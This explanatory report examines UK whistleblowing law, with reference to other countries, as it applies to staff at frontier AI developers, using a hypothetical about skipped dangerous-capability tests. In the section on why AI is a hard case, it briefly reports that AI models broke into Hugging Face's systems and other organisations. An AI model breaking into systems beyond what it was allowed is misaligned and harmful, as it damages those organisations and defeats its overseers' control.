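# Whistleblower protections for AI workers in the UK, Canada, Australia, South Korea and Japan

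## What whistleblower law does, and why AI development tests it

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger that they came across through their work, and whistleblower law protects them from dismissal and other punishment for doing so. The UK's protections come from the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 (PIDA), which added a part to the Employment Rights Act 1996. Canada, Australia, South Korea and Japan each designed their laws differently. All five countries settled the main design before anyone was training today's AI models. Since 2024, employees of frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models) have complained that such laws don't cover much of what worries them.

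### The parts of a whistleblower law

A whistleblower law has to settle who is protected, what they may report, whom they may tell, which kinds of retaliation are unlawful, and what they can claim if their employer retaliates. A claimant has to meet the law's requirements on every point, so even a worker with a grave concern is unprotected if they have the wrong kind of contract or report to the wrong official.

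The UK protects "workers", a legal category that includes more than employees but not everyone who works with an organisation. According to the law firm Withers' briefing *The UK Government Consults On Potential Changes To Whistleblowing Law* (2026), agency workers and trainees count, but volunteers and non-executive directors generally do not.

Legislators have defined what people may report in two ways. A list model protects only reports of breaches of statutes named in a schedule or order. A general model protects reports of broad kinds of wrongdoing or danger, whether or not the conduct breaches a statute. PIDA follows the general model. It covers a "qualifying disclosure", which is information that a worker reasonably believes is in the public interest to disclose and tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. *The Whistleblowing Framework* (2013), a UK Government call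 for evidence on reform, set out six of them: a criminal offence, a failure to comply with a legal obligation, a miscarriage of justice, danger to someone's health and safety, damage to the environment, and the deliberate concealment of any of these. Since April 2026 the statute has also included sexual harassment. Workers need a reasonable belief rather than proof, and they can report harm that is "likely" as well as harm that has already occurred.

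A qualifying disclosure becomes a "protected disclosure" only if it goes to a recipient that the statute allows, and the conditions are stricter for recipients outside the employer. A worker who tells the employer needs little more than the belief just described. A worker can also tell a "prescribed person", a regulator or other official body that a government order names for a given subject, but must then reasonably believe that the information is substantially true and falls within that body's remit, so a report of pollution to a financial regulator gets no protection. Telling anyone else, apart from legal advisers and, for some workers, ministers, is a "wider disclosure". This includes talking to a journalist, and the worker must meet further tests, including that the disclosure was reasonable. Legal 500's *What The Government's Consultation On Whistleblowing Reform Could Mean For Employers*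 (2026) points out that workers generally don't have to try the employer first.

UK law forbids employers from dismissing whistleblowers or subjecting them to "detriment", which means harmful treatment at work such as demotion, exclusion or a bad reference. Whistleblowers can bring a claim in an employment tribunal, the specialist court for workplace disputes. An employee dismissed mainly for making a protected disclosure can claim regardless of length of service, and the usual cap on compensation does not apply.

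That word "because" matters a great deal in any country. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections, and she rejects the reason it gave. According to the paper, almost nobody could prove that the dismissal was retaliation.

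### How the UK Act came about

PIDA grew out of a run of disasters and financial scandals in the 1980s and 1990s. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, and the Clapham rail crash and the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform followed in 1988. The international bank BCCI collapsed in 1991, the year Robert Maxwell's fraud came to light, and Barings Bank failed in 1995. Investigators repeatedly found that staff had known of the danger, but some had been too frightened to speak and others had spoken up without effect. Staff had raised concerns on five occasions before the Zeebrugge disaster, according to Public Concern at Work's *UK submission to TI whistleblower protection project*.

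Public Concern at Work, a charity now called Protect, opened in 1993 to advise people in this position. Protect's *Background* describes three attempts at a law. In 1995 the MP Tony Wright asked the charity and the Campaign for Freedom of Information to draft a bill, which he introduced under a procedure that could do little more than draw attention to the subject. Don Touhig's revised version won unanimous support at its second reading a year later, but the government saw no need for it and it did not get through the Commons. Richard Shepherd's bill succeeded after the 1997 election because the new government supported it. It received Royal Assent on 2 July 1998 and came into force a year later. It applies in Great Britain, and Northern Ireland has a parallel Order.

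Employers' organisations and the Trades Union Congress both supported the Act, probably in part because it was modest. PIDA is employment law. It compensates a worker who suffers for speaking up, but does not require anyone to act on what the worker said. Legal 500 notes that, outside sectors with their own rules, an employer has no general statutory duty to keep a whistleblowing policy, investigate every disclosure or tell the whistleblower what came of it. In 2013 ministers asked whether prescribed persons should have to investigate the disclosures they receive. The Department for Business and Trade's *Understanding the effectiveness of the whistleblowing framework in Great Britain* records that in 2015 Parliament instead required them to report annually. A tribunal examines what the worker reasonably believed and why the employer acted as it did, not whether the oil platform is safe.

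There is still a decent argument for the design. If retaliation is expensive, employers should do less of it, people should speak earlier, and managers should hear of problems while they can still fix them. On this view, the payout is a backstop. Protect regards even a winning case as a sign of failure, because someone has already suffered for speaking up. But it is unclear whether the deterrent works well enough. In *Disclosure of Information*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Dearden (2026) conceded that the framework "may not be operating as effectively as it should".

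A law that only compensates also depends heavily on the other laws around it. After the disasters, Parliament passed new safety and financial rules as well as PIDA. A rail or bank employee who speaks up today can therefore reach a regulator with powers to inspect and order changes, while an AI researcher mostly cannot.

### Why AI is a hard case

Developers know far more than anyone else about what their models can do and how well their safeguards work. Coventry University's *AI Whistleblowers* (2026) gives an example from Meta. Journalists had reported its chatbot behaving badly with children, but outsiders could have taken this for a glitch. Then Reuters obtained an internal document which showed that Meta's standards had permitted "sensual" conversations with children, and that legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved those standards. Outsiders could have found the behaviour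 by testing the chatbot, but not that anyone had approved it.

Official testing has the same limit. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests advanced AI models, sees many of them before release. It does so under voluntary agreements, as IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* explains. AISI's staff can measure a model's capabilities themselves, but few people outside the company can find out whether the developer ran its own tests properly or ignored the results.

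AI workers may also need to raise concerns before any harm has occurred. The investigators of Piper Alpha could work backwards from a wreck, but many of the harms that AI researchers fear, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or the loss of human control over AI systems, have not happened and may never happen. Some of the danger is no longer hypothetical. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* recounts how OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and how versions of Anthropic's Claude breached other organisations. But a researcher worried about the next model usually has no victim to point to, only a test result or a missing test. The Coventry University piece counts early detection as the great advantage of insiders, since they can catch a fault during development, before it affects the public. Earlier warnings are more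 useful, but they create a legal difficulty because it is harder to show that harm is likely.

### The Right to Warn letter

The remaining difficulty is that much of the conduct breaks no law. Thirteen current and former employees of AI companies made this complaint in an open letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. The four still at OpenAI signed anonymously, and Neel Nanda of DeepMind was the only current employee to sign by name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. When he left OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's organisers, refused to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, which supports AI whistleblowers.

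The signatories asked AI companies to commit to four things:

- to neither make nor enforce agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risk, and not to punish such criticism by interfering with pay or shares that the person has already earned;
- to provide a verifiably anonymous way of raising concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation;
- to support open criticism, including in public, so long as trade secrets stay protected;
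- not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

They conceded on the last of these that employees should use an adequate anonymous channel first once one existed, but should remain free to go to the public until then. This is looser than PIDA, under which a worker who goes to the press must meet extra conditions whether or not the employer offers a good channel.

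These requests were made to companies, not legislators, so employees could rely on them only as far as a company chose to bind itself. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, but AIWI found that the policy's promises against retaliation may be voluntary and not legally binding. The request about criticism is still in dispute. *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (IBTimes UK, November 2026) reported that DeepMind staff were challenging a lifelong ban on disparaging the company, which Google said it would ease for new hires.

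The signatories also argued that ordinary whistleblower protections "focus on illegal activity", whereas many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. Most of them came from an American company and presumably had American law in mind. Their claim is right about a list model but too strong for UK law, under which danger to a person's health and safety qualifies even if no rule is broken. It is harder to say whether a fear about a future AI model counts as such a danger.

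The lack of regulation still hurts a British worker, because a breach of the law is usually the simplest thing to report and there is little law on frontier AI to break. The UK has no general statute on it. In the July 2024 King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for legislation, the government promised requirements for developers of the most powerful models. Computer Weekly's *The upcoming King's Speech* was still criticising the lack of a bill 20 months later. Regulators apply existing law, such as data protection or online safety law, to AI within their own sectors. A backbench bill to ban superintelligent AI had no government support when Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described it in the autumn of 2026. PIDA also began as a backbench bill, and it passed only once ministers wanted it.

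The position had not changed by the end of the year. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* listed ten gaps in how the UK handles AI, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models and protection for whistleblowers. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, released at the start of December, Prime Minister Andy Burnham asked AI companies to be transparent and promised to pass a cyber security bill, but did not mention a frontier AI bill. A consultation on whistleblowing law, open from 12 October 2026 to 8 January 2027, covers whether the existing categories capture AI risks. In a speech covered by ITPro, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told developers to "listen when your scientists warn of severe dangers". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objected that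 his plans contained "no obligation on AI developers".

### The evaluation example

A hypothetical case makes the differences between the laws easier to see. A safety researcher works in the London office of a US-owned AI developer. The company tests its models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone to make a biological weapon, before it releases them. The researcher discovers that it released the latest model without running those tests. So far as anyone knows, nobody has come to harm. The case has three variants:

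- **Variant A:** by skipping the tests, the company also broke a legal duty.
- **Variant B:** the company broke only its own published safety policy.
- **Variant C:** the company broke no rule at all, though the model could help someone cause mass harm.

The UK has no frontier AI statute, so the duty in variant A would have to come from somewhere else, perhaps a contract that promised a customer the tests. Breaching that contract could be enough under a general model that covers any legal obligation, but not under a list model unless the company had also breached a listed statute. In variant B, breaking a published policy is not unlawful in itself, so the researcher would need to show either that the company misled someone in a way the law forbids or that people are in danger. In variant C, the researcher could rely only on the danger. The 2024 letter's signatories had this case in mind,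 and it is where the laws differ most.

It also matters that the American parent may be the researcher's real employer, that the evidence consists of confidential test records, and that it is unclear which official body to tell.

In the UK, workers who report broad kinds of wrongdoing or danger can bring a claim in an employment tribunal. Canada makes some retaliation a crime and spreads the rest of its protection across labour and provincial law. Australia has separate regimes for companies and for the public sector. South Korea protects reports of breaches of the statutes listed in a schedule to its main whistleblower Act. Japan also ties protection to a list of statutes, although Protect describes the UK's PIDA as a model for Japan's law.

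## Which concerns UK law protects

Section 43B of the Employment Rights Act 1996 defines a qualifying disclosure. A tribunal applying it must decide whether the worker disclosed information, what they believed about it, and whether those beliefs were reasonable. The wrongdoing or danger they report can occur abroad. A disclosure does not qualify if the worker commits a crime by making it, for instance by breaking official secrets law.

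The safety researcher in the evaluation example could meet most of these requirements fairly easily, but would find it harder to show that the skipped tests fall into one of the listed categories.

### Information and allegation

The Employment Appeal Tribunal (EAT), which hears appeals from employment tribunals, once used a hospital example to distinguish information from allegation. It said that "The wards have not been cleaned for the past two weeks" conveys information, while "You are not complying with Health and Safety requirements" is only an allegation.

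Karen Kilraine's case shows how easily a tribunal could misuse this example. She managed education projects for Wandsworth council in London and complained repeatedly about colleagues. In a December 2009 letter, she complained of "numerous incidents of inappropriate behaviour towards me". In a June 2010 email, she described her line manager's unhelpful response when she reported a safeguarding issue at a school. The employment tribunal rejected both because it thought a statement had to be either information or an allegation. In *Kilraine v Wandsworth LB* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a statement can be both, but that it needs "sufficient factual content and specificity" to be capable of showing one of the listed matters. Kilraine still lost because the letter was too vague, since "inappropriate" could mean almost anything, and the email failed on a separate point about legal duties.

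The setting in which a worker raises a concern can supply some of the facts. The court gave the example of a worker who takes a manager to a ward, points at sharps left lying around and says that the hospital is breaking safety rules. That statement is specific enough because the manager can see the sharps, though it would be too general in a letter.

The researcher can meet this standard in all three variants by stating specific facts, such as "We released the model on Tuesday and nobody had run the biological weapons tests." A general accusation such as "This company no longer cares about safety" would not meet it.

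### Reasonable belief

A worker can be protected even if their concern turns out to be mistaken. In *Babula v Waltham Forest College* (2007), an employee reported what he took to be criminal incitement to religious hatred, although no such offence existed at the time. The Court of Appeal held that his disclosure still qualified because he reasonably believed that the offence existed. By the same reasoning, a researcher who reported that tests had not been run would keep their protection even if another office had run them, so long as the researcher had good grounds for thinking that nobody had.

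Tribunals still make the mistake of requiring proof of wrongdoing rather than a reasonable belief in it. Elena Bibescu, an accountant, told her employer that the man reviewing her work was disqualified from acting as a company director and did not belong to a professional accountancy body. The tribunal rejected the disclosure after finding no proof of a crime or a broken legal duty. In *Elena Bibescu v Clare Jenner Limited t/a Jenner's* (2026), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the tribunal should have asked what she believed, and then whether that belief was reasonable for someone in her position. It sent her detriment claim to a new panel. Her dismissal claim failed because the tribunal had found that the employer dismissed her mainly over her performance and her relationship with the reviewer.

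Taking the worker's position into account could help or hurt an AI researcher. A tribunal may give weight to a specialist's alarm about a test result, but it can expect a specialist to check the test logs before concluding that nobody ran the tests. Experts disagree about how dangerous current models are. This disagreement should help the worker more than the employer, because a tribunal has to accept that people can reasonably hold different views and must not simply substitute its own.

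### The public interest

Parliament added the public interest test in 2013 in response to *Parkins v Sodexho*, to exclude purely private grievances. In that case, an employee complained that he had to operate a machine without supervision, which he said breached his employment contract. The Employment Appeal Tribunal saw no reason to treat a contractual duty differently from any other legal obligation, so workers could present almost any breach of their own contract as whistleblowing.

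The leading case on the new words is the Court of Appeal's *Chesterton Global Ltd & Anor v Nurmohamed & Anor* (2017). Mohamed Nurmohamed ran the Mayfair office of a London estate agency, which had just linked its staff's commission to profits. He believed that the company was misstating costs in its internal accounts by £2 million to £3 million, reducing the commission of about 100 senior managers. The tribunal recognised that he was most worried about his own commission, but found that he also had the other managers in mind and reasonably believed his disclosure to be in the public interest. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision.

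Protect, which intervened in the case, argued that a disclosure should pass the public interest test whenever it served anyone besides the worker. The company argued that the number of affected colleagues could never be enough by itself. The court rejected both rules and told tribunals to consider all the circumstances. It endorsed four factors as a useful guide: how many people's interests the disclosure serves, how important those interests are and how badly the wrongdoing affects them, whether the wrongdoing was deliberate, and how large or prominent the alleged wrongdoer is.

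The evaluation example is an easy case under these factors. The disclosure serves a great many people's interest in being protected from biological weapons, and the developer is prominent. The case is stronger if managers knowingly skipped the tests. The researcher does not need pure motives. Someone angry about a lost promotion still qualifies if they genuinely and reasonably believe that reporting the missing tests is in the public interest, and they can support that belief with good reasons they thought of only afterwards.

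A complaint that managers have cut the safety team's share of computing power would be less clearly protected, because a tribunal might see it as only an internal dispute over resources. The worker would need to explain how the cut affects people outside the team.

### Crimes and legal duties

The list begins with criminal offences and breaches of legal obligations. The UK government's guidance *Whistleblowing* (2026) gives the examples of an employer committing fraud and one without the right insurance.

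The wording on crime covers offences by people other than the employer, so an AI researcher could try to show that a model makes offences by its users likely. This is plausible for a common crime such as fraud, since some users of a popular model will almost certainly try it. It is much less plausible for the attack in the evaluation example, which may never happen.

Variant A, in which the company broke a legal duty, fits the second category. *Parkins* remains good law on the meaning of "legal obligation", so a contract can create the duty. An amendment proposed during the passage of the 2013 reform would have excluded contractual obligations owed only to the worker. The minister opposed it because a breach of someone's contract can also affect the public. Breaking a contractual promise to a customer to run the tests should therefore fit this category.

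The researcher does have to be thinking of a legal duty when they speak up. Kilraine's email contained enough facts but failed on this point, because nothing in her evidence suggested that she had one in mind when she wrote it. Her barrister proposed one only at the hearing. By the time of her appeals she was relying on education and children's legislation that required the council to "make arrangements" for children's welfare. The Court of Appeal held that one unsupportive response from one manager did not suggest that the council had failed to make those arrangements.

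Under *Babula* and *Kilraine*, a worker can be mistaken about the law but must have it in mind when making the disclosure, which is a slightly odd result. A researcher with a safety concern may be thinking about the model rather than the company's contracts, so it would be prudent to name the relevant legal duty in the disclosure, even tentatively.

### Broken safety promises

In variant B the company has broken only its own published safety policy. Section 43B has no category for broken promises or for unethical conduct in general, so the researcher has to connect the broken policy to a legal obligation. In February 2026 an MP asked the minister, Dearden, whether the government would amend the law to protect people who report unethical practices as well as illegal ones.

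A policy on a website does not normally create a contract with its readers. The company could make it binding by writing it into an agreement with a customer, an investor or a government. It could also make a promise about testing in the researcher's own employment contract, and the researcher could then rely on *Parkins*. But an employment contract is more likely to tell staff to follow the policy than to commit the company to it, so the researcher would need to check the wording.

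Consumer law may offer more, because it forbids traders to mislead consumers in ways that are likely to affect what they buy. A company that skips a test could breach this rule if it tells customers that every model is tested, though skipping the test would not mislead anyone in itself. The company might reply that ordinary users did not choose its chatbot because of a safety policy that few of them had read. It could also point to any wording in the policy that describes an aim or reserves the right to change course. It would find it much harder to defend a specific false statement, such as a claim in a published report that the tests took place.

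Company law is a weaker route. Directors of a UK company must act with reasonable care and in the way they think will promote the company's success, but they owe those duties to the company, not the public. They could present an early release as a commercial judgement. The researcher might also face the difficulty Kilraine had with the education statutes she relied on, because a single lapse is weak evidence that someone has breached a very general duty. A disclosure about false statements to investors has a better chance of protection. If a US parent company made the statements, the relevant rules would mostly be American, but UK law can protect disclosures about breaches of foreign law.

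Variant B therefore depends less on the promise than on what the company told people about keeping it. If the company claimed to have run the tests, variant B starts to resemble variant A. If it said nothing, the researcher has only a broken policy and perhaps a reasonable but mistaken belief that the policy was legally binding. *Babula* gives that belief some weight, but the employee in that case was wrong about whether an offence existed. None of the leading cases goes further and protects someone who mistook a voluntary commitment for a legal obligation.

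### Danger without a breach of law

The health and safety category matters most for AI because it is the only one the researcher in variant C can rely on. It covers information suggesting a danger to the health or safety of "any individual". That person may already have been "endangered" or may be in danger now, but a danger that lies in the future must be "likely". In a footnote to *Chesterton*, the Court of Appeal suggested that one of the categories might apply even when nobody was at fault.

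The "individual" does not have to be a colleague; the government gives the example of customers who have eaten contaminated food. Wilson (2026), in *Whistleblowing and interim relief*, describes the case of Brandon Duffy, a hotel worker who said he had warned his manager about open fire escape doors. He was concerned for guests as well as staff. His appeal was about interim relief, a temporary remedy, so it illustrates the kind of danger workers report but is not a ruling on who counts as an "individual".

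Nothing in the wording requires the worker to identify the people at risk, though the leading cases do not decide the point. The researcher could not say who the victims of a biological attack would be or where, whereas diners and hotel guests are at least a describable group. But it would be strange if a danger to one diner counted and a danger to everybody did not.

The word "likely" can exclude warnings about possible breaches. Mr Kraus, a consultant, lost his contract with Penna and claimed it was because he had warned its client, Syltone, about a possible breach of the law. The Employment Appeal Tribunal upheld the decision to strike out his claim. According to the Law Gazette's *Public interest disclosures*, it held that "likely" required more than a possibility or risk that Syltone might fail to comply. CaseMine's *Kraus v. Penna Plc & Anor* lists among the authorities an earlier case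 in which "likely" meant "more probable than not".

In *Babula*, the Court of Appeal said that the Employment Appeal Tribunal's decision in *Kraus* had misinterpreted the section. Thompsons' *Babula v Waltham Forest College* quotes the court's holding that the wording does not "import an implication that the whistle-blower must be right". The worker needs only a reasonable belief that the information tends to show one of the listed matters.

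This helps a worker who overestimates a risk more than one who estimates it carefully. Suppose the researcher thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the model will help someone to kill thousands of people. If the law requires the deaths themselves to be likely, and "likely" means more probable than not, the researcher would not qualify, however generously the tribunal treats their beliefs, because they don't believe the deaths are likely. A colleague who sincerely and reasonably put the chance at 60 per cent would qualify, even if that turned out to be far too high.

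Under the legal obligation category, *Kraus* required the breach itself to be likely. Under the health and safety category, it must be likely that someone will be endangered, and people can be in danger without coming to harm. A ferry that sails with its bow doors open endangers everyone aboard, even if most such crossings end safely. On this reading, the researcher only has to think that releasing the model probably exposes people to a real danger of an attack, not that an attack will probably happen.

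The timing also helps the researcher in the evaluation example. The word "likely" applies only to the future, and the company has already released the model, so the researcher can say that people are in danger now. Before the release, the researcher would have had to say that the company was likely to release the model and so endanger people, which should not be difficult if the company has set a launch date.

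The employer would answer that "endangered" must have some lower limit, since almost every product could contribute to somebody's death. It would also stress that someone has to want a biological weapon, get past the model's safeguards, obtain the materials and succeed in using them. A tribunal could decide that this chain of events is speculation, or it could give weight to the scale of the harm, since a 1 per cent chance of 10,000 deaths is equivalent, on average, to 100 deaths. The better view is probably that a small chance of catastrophe can qualify when there is concrete evidence for it. But neither *Kraus* nor *Babula* was about health and safety, and the leading cases don't set a minimum probability.

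The researcher may lack concrete evidence. The hotel worker could see that the fire doors were open, but a skipped test shows only that the company does not know whether the model is dangerous. The researcher's case becomes much stronger if they can add that the previous model nearly failed the same tests, or that the new one accurately answered some alarming laboratory questions. Staff may therefore be in a worse position at a company that tests nothing than at one that runs the tests and ignores the results.

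### The rest of the list

Miscarriages of justice and environmental damage have little to do with the evaluation example. The government illustrates miscarriages of justice with evidence that never reached a court, and environmental damage with business activities likely to pollute rivers.

The deliberate concealment category covers hiding information only if that information tends to show one of the other listed matters. If managers in variant A delete the record of the skipped tests, the researcher can report both the breach and the deletion. In variant C, the deletion counts only if the missing record tended to show that people were in danger, so the researcher faces the same argument about what "endangered" means. The deletion might still help as evidence, since people rarely hide things they think are harmless.

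The sexual harassment category, in force since 6 April 2026, uses the definition in the Equality Act 2010 (McAleese, 2026, *Whistleblowing & sexual harassment*). Workers could already report harassment, but only under another category. A government factsheet, *Employment Rights Act 2025*, gives danger to health and safety as an example, while McAleese says many disclosures had to be reported as breaches of a legal obligation.

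### Whether AI needs its own category

The addition of sexual harassment is a useful precedent for people who want an AI category. Parliament added it without waiting for a court to rule that the old categories were too narrow, because workers should not have to put an obvious wrong into legal terms before they report it. AI researchers have a harder time putting their concerns into legal terms, and they have to do it before they know whether a tribunal will agree. If they guess wrong, they can lose their jobs with no claim under the whistleblowing rules.

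Some AI harms may fall outside the list. Stephenson Harwood's *The UK Government's New Consultation On Whistleblowing* (2026) reports that the government is asking about AI risks to public safety, national security and critical infrastructure. Danger to public safety is close to the existing health and safety category. But a model that could help a foreign state steal secrets, or bring down a payments system, might not endanger anyone's health. The researcher could instead argue that a crime is likely, but the "likely" test is least helpful here because the offence itself has to be likely.

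The argument for leaving the list alone is that its wording is already very broad. "Any individual" covers people anywhere in the world, the danger need not involve a breach of any law, and under *Babula*, workers are protected even if they are reasonably mistaken. General words like these can apply to new technologies without naming them. Adding a separate category for AI risk might do harm if tribunals took it to mean that the general words did not cover other new dangers. The category would also need a definition. Sexual harassment already had one in equality law, but a definition of AI risk could be too narrow within a few years, or so broad that it covered every complaint about a chatbot.

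The law's unclear probability threshold is a stronger reason to change it than any gap in the subjects it covers. Most of the catastrophes that AI researchers fear would kill or injure people, so the health and safety category already describes them. But a researcher can't tell how probable the danger has to be for the law to protect a disclosure about it. A new category for AI risks that are "likely" to occur would leave the same question open. Parliament would help researchers more by stating that a small chance of very serious harm can be enough, which would also protect workers in other industries, such as an engineer at a chemical plant.

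## Whom a UK worker may tell, from the employer to the press

A worker who makes a qualifying disclosure can still lose protection by making it to the wrong person. Sections 43C to 43H of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* set out the possible recipients, and the conditions for protection generally get harder to meet the further the recipient is from the employer.

| Recipient | Section | What the worker must show besides a qualifying disclosure |
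| --- | --- | --- |
| Employer, or another person responsible for the failure | 43C | For the employer, nothing more. For anyone else, a reasonable belief that the failure is solely or mainly that person's conduct or legal responsibility |
| Legal adviser | 43D | That the worker was obtaining legal advice |
| Minister | 43E | That the employer is a minister's statutory appointee, or a body that has such appointees as members |
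| Prescribed person | 43F | A reasonable belief that the matter is within that person's remit and that the information is substantially true |
| Anyone else | 43G | A reasonable belief that the information is substantially true, no purpose of personal gain, one of three further conditions, and that the disclosure was reasonable |
| Anyone, if the failure is exceptionally serious | 43H | As for 43G, but without the three further conditions |

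Under the original *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, workers also had to act in good faith when they told anyone except a legal adviser. Parliament removed that condition from these sections in 2013.

### The employer, lawyers and ministers

The researcher can make a protected disclosure even to the managers who decided to skip the tests, because the Act counts bringing information to the attention of someone who already knows it as disclosing it.

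Section 43C also lets workers tell someone other than their employer if that person is responsible for the failure. If a London subsidiary employs the researcher but its American parent decided to release the model, the researcher could write to the parent. A customer who bought the untested model would not count, since the customer didn't cause the failure.

An employer can widen this route by authorising staff, in its procedure, to take concerns to an outsider such as an independent hotline. The Act then treats a disclosure to that outsider as a disclosure to the employer. The 2024 *Right to Warn* letter called for a way to raise concerns with a suitable independent organisation. An AI company could give its UK staff legal protection for doing this by naming such an organisation in its procedure.

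The researcher can also tell a lawyer while getting legal advice, and need not believe that the information is substantially true. A lawyer is therefore a sensible person to ask about whom else to tell.

The government's guidance, *Whistleblowing*, describes the route to ministers as being for people who work for a government department or statutory body. A researcher at a private company who writes to the AI minister would have to rely on one of the later sections.

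### Regulators and the "substantially true" test

The "substantially true" test makes a report to a prescribed person harder to protect than an internal one, especially when the evidence is incomplete.

Suppose the researcher finds an empty folder where the test results should be. The empty folder may tend to show that nobody ran the tests, which is enough to raise the matter with a manager. Before going to a regulator, the researcher has to believe that nobody ran them, and should probably check whether another team stored the results elsewhere. The word "substantially" allows for mistakes of detail, such as the wrong release date.

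The test covers allegations as well as information, so adding dramatic claims is risky for the researcher. A researcher can check the claim "Nobody tested whether this model can help make a biological weapon", but can't check "This model will help someone kill thousands of people", which few researchers could reasonably believe. Someone who puts the chance at 2 per cent can say so, and that allegation can be substantially true even if no attack happens. The researcher would still have to show that such a small chance "endangers" anyone.

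To be protected, each message to a regulator must also contain information. Employment Cases Update's *Barton v Royal Borough of Greenwich* describes a worker who reported the council to the data protection regulator and later telephoned the regulator. The tribunal found that he did not reasonably believe the council was breaking data protection law, so his report was unprotected. The call was also unprotected because he disclosed no information in it, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal refused to treat it as part of the report. A researcher who calls a regulator to follow up on an earlier email should therefore repeat the facts.

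### Telling anyone else

A wider disclosure has to meet the same test of truth, and the worker must not make it for personal gain. Selling the story to a newspaper would normally fail, and so presumably would betting against the company's shares before publishing it. The worker must also get through one of three gateways:

- The worker reasonably believes that the employer will subject them to a detriment if they tell the employer or a prescribed person.
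- There is no prescribed person for the failure, and the worker reasonably believes that someone is likely to conceal or destroy evidence if they tell the employer.
- The worker has already told the employer or a prescribed person substantially the same thing.

Reporting internally first is usually simplest, because the worker then only has to prove that they made that report. They can then tell a journalist the original information and how the company responded.

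The UK has no official recipient for AI safety as a whole, but an AI researcher who wants to go straight to a newspaper on that basis must also have grounds to fear that the employer would conceal or destroy evidence. General distrust of management would probably not be enough, but an instruction to keep test results out of writing would strongly support the researcher's case. The employer could argue that some regulator's remit covers the danger, even if that regulator knows little about AI. If the tribunal agreed, the researcher could not rely on this route, however well founded the fear about evidence.

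Even when a gateway applies, the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. The tribunal has to consider who received it, how serious the failure is, and whether the failure is continuing or likely to happen. It also considers whether the disclosure breaches the employer's duty of confidentiality to someone else, which could matter if the test records include a customer's data. If the worker has reported the matter before, the tribunal looks at what the recipient did about it, or might reasonably be expected to have done. If that report was to the employer, the tribunal also looks at whether the worker followed any procedure the employer had authorised.

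The Act sets no waiting period after an internal report. A researcher who reports that an untested model is already in public use has a good argument for waiting days rather than months. That argument is much weaker if the company withdraws the model and starts the tests.

Tribunals tend to prefer recipients who can fix the problem. Linklaters' *Blowing the whistle to the media* quotes the Employment Appeal Tribunal's remark that "you do not go beyond the person who might immediately take action" without special circumstances, and puts the media almost invariably at the bottom of the hierarchy. But sometimes the public need to act. Radonich, in *The legal challenges for FCDO whistleblower Josie Stewart*, cites *Collins v National Trust*, in which a tribunal thought it reasonable to leak a draft report to the press because the risk was imminent and the leak enabled people to get further specialist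 advice. An AI researcher could make a similar argument if the model's users could protect themselves once they knew about the danger. This argument is stronger for a model that gives dangerous medical advice than for one that might help a terrorist.

### Exceptionally serious failures

Section 43H removes the need for a gateway if the failure is "of an exceptionally serious nature". The conditions on truth, personal gain and reasonableness still apply, but the only reasonableness factor listed in section 43H is the recipient's identity.

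Radonich gives two examples of claimants who met this standard. One gave the police documents about a murder, and the other revealed that UN contractors working against sex trafficking in Bosnia were visiting brothels. He expects a judge to consider the seriousness of the harm, the number of potential victims and who was responsible. The first two factors should favour a worker who discloses that a model could help cause mass deaths.

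Section 43H requires the failure to be exceptionally serious and does not mention what the worker reasonably believed. Read literally, this means a researcher who goes straight to the press risks a tribunal later judging the danger to be less grave than it seemed. The test is a bad fit for AI because experts disagree about how grave its dangers are.

The kind of wrongdoing the researcher relies on also matters. In variant A, a broken contract with a customer may be the easiest way to make the disclosure qualify, but it is hardly the exceptionally serious failure that section 43H requires. The researcher would do better under that section to rely on the danger to life, though that is harder to establish.

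### Josie Stewart and the BBC

The most prominent recent case about going to the press involves Josie Stewart, a Foreign Office civil servant who had worked at the British embassy in Kabul. She volunteered in the department's crisis centre during the evacuation of Afghanistan in August 2021. Her colleague Raphael Marshall later told a parliamentary committee that the evacuation had been chaotic, and ministers publicly disputed his account. Stewart says in *Protecting public interest whistleblowers* that she took no action until she saw what she regarded as false or misleading statements undermining his evidence.

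According to a preliminary ruling by the Employment Tribunal (2023), Stewart gave an anonymous interview to a BBC Newsnight journalist on 7 December 2021. The following month she sent the journalist screenshots of two sensitive emails related to a story that the government had prioritised animals over people. The journalist posted images of the emails online on 27 January 2022, accidentally identifying her. The Foreign Office suspended her within days, revoked her security clearance and eventually dismissed her because it had no role for someone without clearance.

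In its main judgment in February 2025, the tribunal found that the interview was a protected disclosure and that it was "reasonable for the claimant to go to the UK's public service broadcaster" (Markson, 2025, *Ex-FCDO official wins 'landmark' whistleblowing case*). Marshall's allegations were already public and ministers were denying them. According to Linklaters, Stewart had inferred that Marshall resigned under pressure, and the tribunal thought she could reasonably expect a poor reception if she raised similar concerns internally.

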